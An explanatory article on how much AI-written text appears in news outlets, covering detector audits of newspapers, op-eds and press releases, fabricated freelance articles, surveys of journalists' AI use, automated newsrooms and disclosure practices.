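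A sample can reach 11.2% with only about a fifth of its articles from such sites. Suppose an auditor collects 1,008 articles from the three big national papers, where about 0.7% contain AI text, and 274 from the general run of web articles, where about half do. Pangram would flag roughly 7 of the first group and 137 of the second, or 144 of 1,282. An auditor who sampled only small local newspapers, including some from the chains that use AI most, could get about the same share.

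## Who supplies the AI-written text: staff, outside writers or paying clients?

RuntimeWire has not said publicly how many of its 144 flagged articles were staff reporting, contributor content or paid content. Other counts suggest that people outside the newsroom supply much of the AI text on news sites. At three national newspapers in the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged opinion pieces more than six times as often as news articles, and guest writers wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. By June 2026, nearly half of the press releases on the largest American distribution service contained AI text.

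Suppose Pangram attributes 80% of an article to a language model. If a staff reporter wrote it for a paper that bans chatbots, she broke a rule and her editor missed it. If her paper allows chatbots and she checked every fact, nobody did anything wrong. If it's a freelancer's feature, the people in it may not exist, which would be worse. If a client paid for the space, the main question is whether the label makes that clear to readers.

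An editor also needs to know who supplied the flagged articles to decide what to fix. If most of them are advertisements, a new rule for reporters will change very little.

### Guest columns at three national newspapers

For their newspaper study, Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion pieces that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.1% of those from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. Among articles published from June to September 2025, it flagged 4.56% of 3,420 opinion pieces and 0.71% of the same papers' news articles.

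| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *The New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |

Across the whole collection, 219 writers had at least one flagged piece, and most of them wrote for the papers only occasionally. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates of flagged pieces, while the rate for veteran columnists was under 0.5%. The researchers point out that guests generally lack a newsroom's editorial routines and support. It probably also matters that papers invite senators and chief executives for reasons other than their writing, whereas writing is a columnist's job.

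Pangram labelled 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed and the rest, about 0.6% of all the summer's opinion pieces, AI-generated. Under RuntimeWire's rule of at least half, the 4.56% share could therefore fall to as low as about 0.6%.

A year later, Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest pieces that the same three papers had published over about a month. Ten were at least 80% AI-written and another 40 were partly so, which means 16% contained some AI text. This figure isn't directly comparable with Maryland's 4.56%, because Semafor counted only guests, while Maryland included staff columnists, whom Pangram hardly ever flags. If guests wrote half of the Maryland pieces and accounted for nearly all the flags, their rate in 2025 was already about 9%. The two counts also used different versions of the detector.

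Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor article, was surprised that the number was so low. He guessed that language models don't write well enough for these pages and that contributors are a little afraid of embarrassment.

Two of the papers have rules against the AI use that Pangram seems to have found. The *Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", and the *Post* makes guests confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Pangram flagged 17 of the *Post*'s guest pieces as wholly or partly AI-written. One, which scored 100%, was a column by the provost of Dartmouth College about AI cheating at universities. He told Semafor that he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that the *Post* had edited it several times. The provost, who is from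 Venezuela, also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

His account is plausible, since Pangram flagged most of the scientific abstracts in an earlier test after a chatbot had only lightly refined them. Even so, he would have broken the *Post*'s rule. But the rule, taken literally, also forbids using a spell-checker, so many honest contributors presumably break it too.

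### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down government bond yields. The two men had worked together under George Soros, so the column attracted attention on Wall Street and in Washington. It contained sentences in a style many readers associate with chatbots, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management". The economist Claudia Sahm ran the column through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI, and posted the result.

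"Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller says in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, and he compares using a chatbot to using a calculator for maths problems. He denies that AI wrote "the whole thing" and says he rejected many of its suggestions. He considers the question irrelevant because his name is on the piece and the message is his.

Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, defended him. Gigot said what matters is whether a contributor's piece makes an original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length a column in which Gigot said that his own staff may not let AI draft anything and that young writers who won't learn to write for themselves should leave the business. But he argued that outside contributors are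 not professional writers, and that many politicians and executives already employ speechwriters or hire a firm to write for them. He asked how different that is from using AI to streamline an essay.

Others found the comparison persuasive. The Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal said that prominent people had long published op-eds "entirely written by some underling" without much controversy, and that in the long run all that matters is whether the writing is good. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, is much more hostile to AI columns but concedes that many op-eds are no more the named author's work than a politician's speech is. Human ghostwriters, however, do at least talk to the person whose name will go on the piece.

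Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that AI use raises doubts about how much time and thought went into a piece. Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the technology investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" to publish such a column without disclosing the AI use in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Nover that using AI for an entire piece breaks current norms and that the *Journal* should at least have disclosed it. He also criticized the prose. Few people seem to have attacked the column's argument about bonds because of the AI use. Pachal (2026) observes in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point* that the critics thought the piece was low-effort, not wrong.

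Newspapers have long run ghostwritten op-eds, so the ghostwriter comparison answers the objection that an op-ed's words must be the author's own. But it is a weak argument against disclosure, because if newspapers have not disclosed ghostwriters, that is as much a reason to start naming them as to stay silent about chatbots. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) accepts the comparison and still says papers should disclose substantial AI use.

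Gigot's test is also hard to apply to strangers. He was confident that the column reflected Druckenmiller's genuine opinion because the paper had known Druckenmiller for years. An editor who receives a fluent essay from an unknown professor cannot tell from the text whether the argument began with the professor or the chatbot. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, complains that AI writing can end the career of anyone who isn't a billionaire.

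A case from earlier that month lends this some support. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* added a note at the top of a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann after readers questioned its prose. The note said that Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Hausmann may well have used AI less than Druckenmiller did, but the two papers had different rules.

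The *Journal*'s rule seems unusual. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied said they would accept AI-written op-eds. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the *Journal*'s newsroom staff and the paper's union raised concerns about the precedent. Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors". His department is separate from the newsroom and has its own AI policy.

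If the Druckenmiller column were one of RuntimeWire's 144, the flag would be correct in that a chatbot helped write the column. Whether the flag was also evidence of an editorial failure would depend on which paper had published the column.

### The freelancer who invented a town

In the summer of 2025, several publications discovered that articles they had bought were probably made up. At least six British and American outlets, including WIRED, Business Insider and the free-speech magazine *Index on Censorship*, had published articles under the name Margaux Blanchard since April.

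Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, which publishes long reported features, exposed her. It isn't known whether "she" is a woman, or one person. In early August he received a pitch about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. He thought it sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise the perfect pitch for Dispatch. He could find nothing about Gravemont online, so he asked how she had heard of it. She described public records requests, conversations with former trainees and an interview with a miner. When he asked to see the records requests, she ignored the question but told him she would ideally spend five to seven days in the town, for £500.

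The town does not exist, and Furedi alerted the trade publication Press Gazette. Its reporting, published as *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), found that Blanchard's articles were full of named people who left no trace online. For instance, WIRED's feature about couples who married inside video games quoted a Chicago officiant who specialised in weddings on Twitch and Discord, but Tobitt could not find her. WIRED had already removed that feature two weeks after it ran in May. Business Insider took down two personal essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's questions, and *Index on Censorship* and others then removed articles too.

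WIRED later said it became suspicious when the writer insisted on an unusual method of payment, and admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the story. In 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, also found that it had published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. It noticed only when the name on the invoice didn't match, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*.

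In these cases, a place on a map and a bank detail gave the writer away. A detector might well have flagged the articles too, but it would have given them the same kind of score as the column by Dartmouth's provost, who is a real person. The serious failure at WIRED was that nobody called the officiant, and it would have been just as bad if a person had made her up without a chatbot.

Furedi also thought Blanchard could get away with faking an op-ed or an essay about mental health, but not a report that required her to go somewhere and talk to people. If he is right, fabricated articles will be most common in the cheap formats that outlets buy from people they have never met.

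### Press releases

Companies are another large source. In Pangram's press-release study, Aerts reports a scan of 178,672 English-language releases on PR Newswire, which companies pay to distribute their announcements. Over 12 months, 34% contained AI text. The weekly share rose from 22% in August 2025 to a peak of 48% in June 2026.

These figures include releases with any AI text, so 48% is not comparable with RuntimeWire's 11.2%. Pangram classified only a quarter of the flagged releases as fully AI-generated and the rest as mixed. But the median flagged release was 52% AI-written, so at least half of the flagged releases would meet RuntimeWire's threshold. That is at least 17% of the year's releases, and perhaps at least 24% in the peak week.

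A few clients can shift the total. HelloNation, which produces magazine-style marketing articles for local businesses, issued 2,265 of the releases. Pangram classified 2,198 of them as fully AI-generated, about one in seven of the fully AI-generated releases in the study. Advertising had the highest share of releases containing any AI text, at 64%, compared with 25% for banking and financial services. Two cheaper distributors, PRWeb and Newswire.com, had nearly twice PR Newswire's rate.

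Pangram Labs ran the study with its own detector, and reports of widespread AI writing help it sell that detector. Press releases are also formulaic, and the company warns that its detector is less reliable on template-based writing. However, finance, energy and biotechnology had the lowest rates, and their releases are surely among the most formulaic. Templates don't explain why the share doubled in a year, either. Pangram also didn't simply choose the highest estimate available. It rescanned the releases from an earlier academic study, which had estimated AI use from word frequencies, and concluded that such studies had overestimated it.

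### How company text reaches news sites

PR Newswire sends releases directly to newsrooms and financial terminals. What happens next determines whether an auditor would recognise the result as company text.

Often a reporter takes a quotation from the release and writes the rest herself. Russell and colleagues give an example from an article in California's *Calexico Chronicle*. Pangram labelled the article human-written but flagged one quotation, about a grant for shade and greenery on school campuses, as AI-generated. The researchers think somebody supplied the quotation to the reporter, who may not have known how it was produced. Press Gazette found more deliberate cases on platforms where journalists request expert comment. People with no real expertise, some possibly using false names, sent in AI-written answers, and major outlets quoted them. The brands behind them gained a mention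 and sometimes a link, which helps a website's search ranking.

Some sites publish the whole release instead. In October 2025, the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer carried Business Wire's *Research Study Uncovers Extent of AI-Created Content in American News* (2025), a press release about the Maryland newspaper study. The distributor's name appeared in the first line, where a news agency's name would normally go, and a note below labeled the text a press release and linked to the original.

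Syndicated articles are harder to spot because they can look much like any other news story. A syndication service offers finished articles to many sites at once. On 15 September 2026 the Californian television station KESQ published Pangram's *In June, nearly 50% of press releases were written with AI* (2026) on its website and listed Stacker, a syndication company, as the author. Two weeks later, two sister radio stations ran Pangram's *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* (2026) in their news sections with identical timestamps. The article describes how a service that matches journalists with sources had filled up with AI-written pitches. It first appeared on the blog of Pangram Labs, which sells a way to detect such pitches.

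KESQ's article would be hard to assign to one of RuntimeWire's groups. No one at the station wrote it, so it isn't staff reporting. It came from a company with something to sell, but that alone doesn't make it paid content, because the company may have paid the syndicator, the station or nobody. An auditor sorting by byline would see "Stacker" and might reasonably call it contributor content.

Syndicated columns create a similar problem without any company involved. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated answers in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that many newspapers publish online. One columnist's use of a chatbot could produce flags at dozens of papers whose own reporters never used one.

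### Staff reporters

The evidence about staff is weaker, partly because bylines rarely show who is on staff. Of the 1,453 writers with flagged news articles in the Maryland collection, 54.8% mainly produced mixed articles, and 36.1% relied mostly on AI-generated text. But these writers include freelancers and anyone else with a byline. One reporter seems to have taken stories from 2021, which Pangram classified as human, and republished them in AI-assisted versions.

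Press Gazette's tracker of AI mistakes lists some cases from newsrooms, but often describes the people involved only as writers. *The New York Times* published a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that turned out to be an AI-generated summary of his views. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT for editing, against the site's policy. *The Sydney Morning Herald* also removed an article after its author admitted using AI to write it, but she was an academic and presumably not on the staff.

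An audit like RuntimeWire's would probably rank the first two cases in the wrong order. The *Times* story would have fallen far below the threshold of half, because one invented quotation makes up a tiny part of a news article. Crikey's articles could easily have exceeded it if ChatGPT had reworded most of the sentences. Yet the *Times* attributed false words to a politician, while Tobitt mentions a broken rule but no false statement in Crikey's articles.

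### What is unknown about the 144

None of these counts can supply RuntimeWire's missing breakdown, because each covers different outlets and most define AI writing more loosely. Even the number of articles in each group is not public. If, for illustration, the 1,282 articles comprised 1,000 staff reports, 150 contributed pieces and 132 paid ones, both of the following divisions would produce the published total.

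| Group | Articles | Flags if clients supply most AI text | Flags if all groups use AI equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporting | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 112 (11%) |
| Contributor content | 150 | 30 (20%) | 17 (11%) |
| Paid content | 132 | 94 (71%) | 15 (11%) |
| Total | 1,282 | 144 (11.2%) | 144 (11.2%) |

Reporters may hardly use AI for drafting while the outlets sell space to clients who do, or reporters may have written 112 of the 144 flagged articles. The full report, which is available to subscribers, may show which is closer to the truth if RuntimeWire had a sound way to classify articles like KESQ's.

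## How much do newsrooms use AI, and for what?

Most journalists now use AI in some form, but surveys suggest they use it far more for transcribing interviews and looking things up than for writing articles. In Britain in 2024, 49% of journalists used AI for transcription at least once a month, and 10% used it for first drafts. A few outlets let AI write nearly everything. They employ so few people that they would barely affect a survey of journalists, yet some publish thousands of articles a month.

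Surveys often count reporters as people who "use AI" whether they have software transcribe an interview or have a chatbot draft the story from the transcript. Pangram should find a lot of AI-generated text in a story the chatbot drafted, but none in a story the reporter wrote herself from the transcript, because no language model chose her words.

### Where the 82% and the 10% come from

Earlier in 2026, RuntimeWire reported that 82% of journalists use AI and that 10% of UK journalists use it for first drafts. The two figures come from separate surveys with very different questions.

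The 82% is from *State of Journalism 2026* (2026), an annual survey of journalists by Muck Rack, which runs a public relations platform. Nearly 900 journalists took part, according to The PR Net's *Muck Rack Launches Its State of Journalism 2026 Report*. The survey listed AI tools, and 18% of the journalists used "none of the listed tools", as The Magazine Manager's *Tool Of The Trade* quotes the report. The 82% is everyone else. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, at 47%, ahead of Gemini at 22% and Claude at 12%. But the list also covers transcription tools, so the 82% could include reporters who have never used a chatbot.

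The 10% comes from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*. Between 29 August and 4 November 2024, researchers emailed 18,263 journalists picked at random from a media database and received 1,004 usable responses. The survey defined AI and asked how often respondents used it for each of 31 tasks. For "generating first drafts of text articles", 10% said they did so at least monthly. The definition included simple rule-based automation, but filling in data-driven templates was a separate task, so the 10% probably mostly used chatbots.

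Monthly use includes journalists who use AI only occasionally. When the researchers ranked tasks by daily use, the tasks tied for fourth place were at 4% and drafting ranked lower, so at most about 4% of British journalists drafted articles with AI every day. The answers were about two years old by the time of RuntimeWire's audit, and the share may well have risen since.

The same survey shows how much the wording matters. When the researchers first asked journalists how often they used AI in their journalism, 36% said never. After a list of specific tasks reminded them of uses like captions and grammar checks, the share who had never used it fell to 16%.

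The survey's response rate was low. The researchers calculated 5.5%, though the true rate was probably somewhat higher. Respondents were older and more often male than British journalists in general. The researchers think men may have been more likely to answer because they are more interested in AI.

### What journalists use AI for

Two newer surveys, which also give results by task, found that more journalists are using AI. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (2026), by Guy Abramo, covers a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, another public relations company. The share who use no AI tools fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. In Australia, Medianet found that 54% of journalists use generative AI, up from 37% in 2024.

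| Task | UK, autumn 2024 (at least monthly) | Cision, 2026 | Medianet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 49% | 41%, including summaries of interviews | 46% |
| Translation | 33% | – | – |
| Copy-editing or proofreading | 30% | – | 39% |
| Research | 22% | 43%, including fact-checking | 45% |
| Summarising documents | – | – | 50% |
| Brainstorming | 16% | 48%, including headlines | – |
| Parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | – | – |
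| Fact-checking | 12% | – | – |
| First drafts | 10% | – | – |

The columns don't show a trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Medianet's percentages also seem to cover only the journalists who use AI, since 66% are listed as using ChatGPT but only 54% of all respondents use any such tool. If the task figures have the same base, the 50% who use AI to summarise documents are about 27% of all the journalists surveyed.

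Drafting isn't among the uses that Cision and Medianet report as most common. Abramo concludes that the story itself "remains firmly in human hands". Cision's own report, as quoted in The Magazine Manager's *The Newsroom AI Shift*, makes the slightly weaker claim that journalists are "largely avoiding AI for the final creation" of content.

Large newsrooms allow fairly similar uses of AI. *The New York Times* uses an internal tool, News Agent, to search its archive, check articles against the stylebook and analyse documents. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool called News Agent* that more than 100 of the paper's journalists put about 4,500 questions to one of News Agent's forerunners, the Epstein Files Engine, between February and mid-June. A detector would not pick up this use in the published articles. According to AllSides' *How News Sources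 Are Using AI* (2026), Zach Seward, who directs AI initiatives at the *Times*, says reporters may let AI draft the copy around an article, such as headlines and text for search engines. Fox News has an AI editing tool that checks style and broken links but says it won't use AI to generate editorial copy.

Other outlets go further. *Newsweek* has permitted AI-assisted writing since 2023, as long as journalists supervise every step. *The Washington Times* publishes some articles under the byline "The Washington Times AI News Desk" and says its editors review and approve them.

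The BBC's Style Assist is harder to classify. According to State of Digital Publishing, it rewrites regional stories in the BBC's house style, which can take a person about 30 minutes, and a journalist approves each story before publication. The BBC might reasonably call this an editing tool, but the model may have written most of the published text, and Pangram could flag it as AI-written.

AI is also less embedded in most newsrooms than the 82% might suggest. In the Reuters Institute survey, 60% of British journalists who could answer said their newsroom had integrated AI to some extent, but three-quarters of those called the integration limited, and only 1% of all who answered said it was complete. The Future Newsrooms Study 2026, by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, surveyed 448 people in 86 countries, most of them in senior roles. Most newsrooms (61%) offer no formal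 training in new skills, according to *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026). Lack of technical skill was the most common obstacle to using AI, also at 61%, ahead of cultural resistance at 52%.

### Why surveys and detectors can disagree

One heavy AI user can greatly raise a detector's count of AI-written articles but adds only one person to a survey's count of AI users. The business site Quartz had such a user in October 2026.

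Waugh (2026) found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter had published at least 52 articles on Quartz on 8 October, on topics including dog breeds for children, stock market moves and cybersecurity. Most of the site's daily articles were rewrites of other outlets' reporting. Waugh estimates the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day. That is around 385 words per article and, in an eight-hour day, one article every nine minutes. The AI detector Made By Humans rated one Quartz feature as 100% AI-written. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and seems to put its original journalism into newsletters and fill the website with articles that are cheap to produce.

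Suppose, for example, that a newsroom has ten reporters. Seven use AI only for transcription, two don't use it at all, and one drafts articles with a chatbot. A survey would find that 80% use AI and 10% use it for first drafts, which is close to the two figures that RuntimeWire reported.

The same survey answers can come from newsrooms with very different shares of AI-written articles. Suppose one of ten reporters uses AI to draft articles. If that reporter publishes 52 AI-drafted articles a day and the other nine each write one without AI, then 52 of the day's 61 articles are AI-written, or 85%. If all ten write 20 articles a month and that reporter has the chatbot draft just one, then AI wrote one article in 200, or 0.5%.

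One prolific reporter could also change the result of an audit of RuntimeWire's size. If a sample of 1,282 articles included all 52 from that day at Quartz, and Pangram flagged every one, they would make up 36% of 144 flags. Removing them would lower the flagged share from 11.2% (144 of 1,282) to 7.5% (92 of 1,230). RuntimeWire has not said publicly whether its sample included Quartz.

The same effect is milder in the Maryland newspaper study, where 4.2% of the writers had flagged articles but 9.1% of the articles were flagged. It is most extreme at an AI newsroom like RuntimeWire, which published about 49 articles a day this autumn but had only one person a survey could have interviewed.

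The two counts could also differ for other reasons. In Britain, 14% of journalists used AI daily for grammar checking or copy-editing. They could truthfully say they never draft with AI, yet Pangram might flag their articles if the AI reworded enough sentences. News sites also publish text by politicians, marketing companies and others whom a survey of journalists would not cover.

Some journalists may not want to admit how they use AI. Story research ranked fourth among uses of AI when the Reuters Institute asked journalists about their own work, but eighth when it asked what they had seen at their outlet. The researchers suggest that some people don't feel comfortable telling colleagues that they use AI for research. If so, journalists are probably even less comfortable admitting that they draft with it, though an anonymous survey should reduce the problem.

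### Openly automated newsrooms

The roughly 30 AI-native outlets in the database that Kahn cites differ mainly in how much a person checks before publication.

Forkast, which covers the business of AI agents, has no human writers, editors or fact-checkers. Its *AI Use Policy* describes AI reporters called "beat-minds", which find sources, pitch stories and write them. An "editor-mind" then scores each draft for qualities such as sourcing and depth, and a story needs 80 points to be published. The founder provides money and strategic direction but makes no editorial decisions. People review the permanent pages, such as the ethics policy, but not the news stories.

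The Dissent, which covers San Francisco, is a spare-time project of Dakota Carrasco, a portfolio analyst at the investment firm BlackRock. It costs less than $1,000 a month to run. Carrasco gave the agents names and personalities, including a city hall reporter called Bex Connolly who is "skeptical without being snide". Ingram thinks names make it easier to notice when one agent behaves differently from the rest. Most of what the agents publish is news aggregated from other outlets.

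Redazione Zero, in Italy, also publishes without human review. Every morning, two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news independently. The system chooses and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block any that seem wrong. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, told Kahn that "the consequences are borne by me", and he has set the strictest rules where a mistake could do the most harm. The site does not cover crime or courts at all, and it may not give medical advice. It has published four corrections, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*. That could mean that its articles are accurate or that few people check them. (Abu-Fadel's article is itself an example of AI drafting. A chatbot called The Copilot wrote the draft, and she edited it.)

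Three other outlets that Abu-Fadel describes are more selective:

- Moj Kraj, in Croatia, monitors more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities. Its system produces about 100 drafts a day, of which only 20 to 30 score highly enough for publication.
- Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, publishes routine summaries automatically. But the founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every report on a town hall meeting. He says the AI drafts are about 90% ready.
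- *Journal Métro*, in Montreal, has one human employee, the editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud, who verifies every draft.

### Bought-up titles and a site with invented reporters

Other publishers are less open. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media for the technology site Futurism. The company buys publications with a reputation in a field such as space travel, parenting or business news, then fills their websites with AI-generated articles. The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month across the network. They also found fake writers and plagiarism, and former insiders told them that the company had fired a large share of its human writers in 2024. The company deleted a lot of material when the reporters began asking questions. It said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views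 a month, a number that outsiders can't easily verify.

Such purchases make it harder to count AI-written news accurately. An auditor who samples from an established list of outlets to avoid junk sites may still pick an outlet with a respected name whose staff has left.

The Wire by Acutus, which had no established reputation, came to light when a reporter called Michael Chen emailed a request for comment to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode. The questions were loaded, and Calvin could find no record that Chen worked at The Wire. He forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs a non-profit called The Midas Project, and Pangram flagged the email as AI-generated.

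Johnston's investigation, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, covered all 94 articles the news site had published since late December 2025. A scan, apparently also with Pangram, labelled 69% of them fully AI-generated and another 28% partly AI-generated. Between 69% and 97% of the articles would therefore meet RuntimeWire's threshold of at least half AI-generated text.

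Unusually, the evidence went well beyond the detector's results. The site's code included a button marked "Generate Story Draft", and anyone with a web browser could retrieve its internal editing records. An AI reviewer had checked each story for problems such as inaccurate quotes. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and the site typically published the story 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories "needs_revision", but the site published all of them. The quotations were often real, because bots using invented names had emailed real people for comment.

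Johnston also looked into who was behind the site. It had very few shares on X, and about half came from the president of Novus Public Affairs, a PR firm. The articles tended to favour causes that a PR firm's clients might pay for. One Novus client is a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The evidence is circumstantial, and the link to OpenAI is indirect. But if Novus ran the site, the articles would count as paid content, and an auditor who sorted by byline would have classed them as staff reporting.

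### The case for AI drafting

Speed is AI's most obvious advantage, and for some news it is worth a lot of money. Ingram gives the example of Bloomberg, which can charge a high price for its terminals because traders want certain facts before anyone else has them. According to AllSides, Jennifer Cunningham, *Newsweek*'s editor-in-chief, expects the gap between newsrooms that embrace AI and those that shun it to become obvious within "the next several months and years".

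I think a better argument for using AI is that it can help cover news that nobody would otherwise cover. Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the Associated Press, wrote in leaked internal messages that local newsrooms are so short of money that they are looking for help everywhere, and that "resistance is futile". The agency said the discussion did not reflect its overall position. Florent Daudens, who founded a company that builds AI agents for journalists, told Aspen Digital that a good prompt saves a reporter twenty minutes, while a good workflow "changes what a single person can cover in a week". He has a product to sell, but De Leon's town hall reports are a plausible example. If no reporter would otherwise follow the meeting, a draft that is 90% ready and then carefully edited is a real gain for Tucson.

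Much of what these outlets publish repackages news that someone else has already gathered. Quartz mostly rewrites and The Dissent mostly aggregates. Forkast acknowledges that it does no interviews and has no confidential sources. Such sites can make news cheaper to read, but they add little to what is known and depend on other newsrooms continuing to pay reporters. Low costs don't guarantee a profit either, and Tucson Daily Brief, for example, does not yet make one.

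### The case against it

The most common objection is that language models get things wrong. Seward tells *Times* staff to "never trust output from an LLM" and to treat it like a source they have just met. A reporter who follows that advice has to check every claim in a draft, which uses up some of the time the draft saved. The Maryland fact-check found errors in far more AI-labelled articles than human-labelled ones, which suggests that many newsrooms skip this step. Acutus shows that adding an AI reviewer doesn't help if nobody acts on its findings.

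Copying is harder for an editor to spot. The *Times* dropped a freelance reviewer, Alex Preston, after he used AI to help draft a book review and it introduced similarities to an earlier review in *The Guardian*. Readers noticed, and a *Times* spokesperson called it "a serious violation" of the paper's standards, according to AllSides. A chatbot can supply someone else's phrases without any sign that they are borrowed, so a writer may copy without knowing it.

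AI outlets can also copy each other. After RuntimeWire's Black Hat scoop, Citybiz, a site where companies pay to publish press releases, ran its own AI-written version. Ingram worries about a chain of machines rewriting each other's stories, though he wonders whether that is any worse than reporters doing the same. It could be, because a reporter rewriting a rival's story may know enough to question a strange claim.

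Ingram expects AI to take new reporters' first jobs and thinks the journalists who remain will need to offer something it can't. Aspen Digital reports that unions at *The New York Times*, ProPublica and the newspaper chain McClatchy have raised formal concerns about AI. Publishers often answer that AI will free reporters from drudgery for more ambitious work.

The Reuters Institute survey offers little support for that answer. British journalists who used AI more often were more likely to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Those who never used it were the most satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work. The survey can't show which came first, and journalists with a lot of routine work may simply have more reason to try AI. But the researchers also suggest that AI creates new chores, such as writing prompts, cleaning data and checking the output.

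## Do news outlets tell readers when AI wrote an article?

American newspapers usually don't tell readers when AI wrote an article. The University of Maryland team read 200 flagged articles from its newspaper study and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI. Most Americans say they want to be told, but a label tends to lower their trust, so an outlet that discloses AI use can end up less trusted than one that doesn't.

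The law rarely requires news outlets to tell readers when AI wrote an article. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required labels on some AI-written text, but not if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. New York's legislature has passed a bill about AI in news, but it cannot have taken effect yet.

### The check of 200 newspaper articles

For this check, Russell and colleagues took each of the 200 articles from a different newspaper. They searched the article for a statement that AI had helped to make it, and the newspaper's website for a public policy on AI.

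The 7 disclosures are 3.5% of the articles. If the 200 newspapers were a random sample of those with flagged articles, the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate would be about 1.7% to 7%. Twelve newspapers had a public policy that allows AI, two had one that bans it, and the researchers found no policy for the other 186. The paper's count of 12 newspapers with any policy omits the two bans.

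Many news reports and the University of Maryland's news item still give the October 2025 preprint's figures of 5 disclosures in 100 articles and seven newspapers with a policy. Those figures were correct for the smaller sample. If the later sample of 200 includes those 100 articles, only 2 of the added 100 had a disclosure, but the difference between 5 and 2 could easily be chance.

In the first 100 articles, the only disclosures were in environmental stories such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts. *Oregon Live*, for example, says in one forecast that "Generative AI was used to produce a draft of this story". Each newspaper counts once, so a chain that labels hundreds of weather reports has little influence on the result. That probably doesn't matter much, because so few of the study's flagged articles were about the weather that disclosure would still be rare if all of those were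 labeled.

A few of the 193 articles without a disclosure could be false positives. In some others, a chatbot may only have polished the reporter's own writing, which many editors would see no need to mention.

The preprint also compared articles with the newspapers' own rules. Of seven newspapers whose policies call for disclosure, five had complied and two had not. Pangram also labelled articles in the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily* AI-generated, although both papers ban AI text. Editors at the *Daily*, a student newspaper, can fire staff for using it. The preprint calls the *Post* and *Daily* cases violations, but a detector's label can't establish that without some evidence of how the articles were made.

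None of the ten reporters whose careers the team followed told readers about any AI use either. The researchers wrote to those with a public email address and got no replies. Daniel Trielli, who teaches journalism at Maryland, told the university that the silence was the "most jarring" finding. He teaches students that openness is part of a journalist's deal with the public.

### What newsroom policies require

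Outlets write their own rules, and some deliberately keep them loose. The Austin Chronicle, a local Texas paper, calls its policy "closer to a statement of purpose" than a fixed list, because the technology changes so fast that a list would soon be out of date.

Other outlets ban AI text. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* prohibits text that AI has generated or line-edited, including in pitches and newsletters. The science magazine will not commission a contributor again if it discovers that AI "substantially produced" the work, but it allows "light copy-editing" with AI. Line-editing usually means improving sentences and copy-editing means correcting them, but a chatbot asked to fix the grammar may well do both.

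The technology site Ars Technica allows AI tools to suggest a better sentence, but only a person may put it into the article. Reporters may also use approved tools for research as long as they tell their editors, though the policy does not require them to tell readers.

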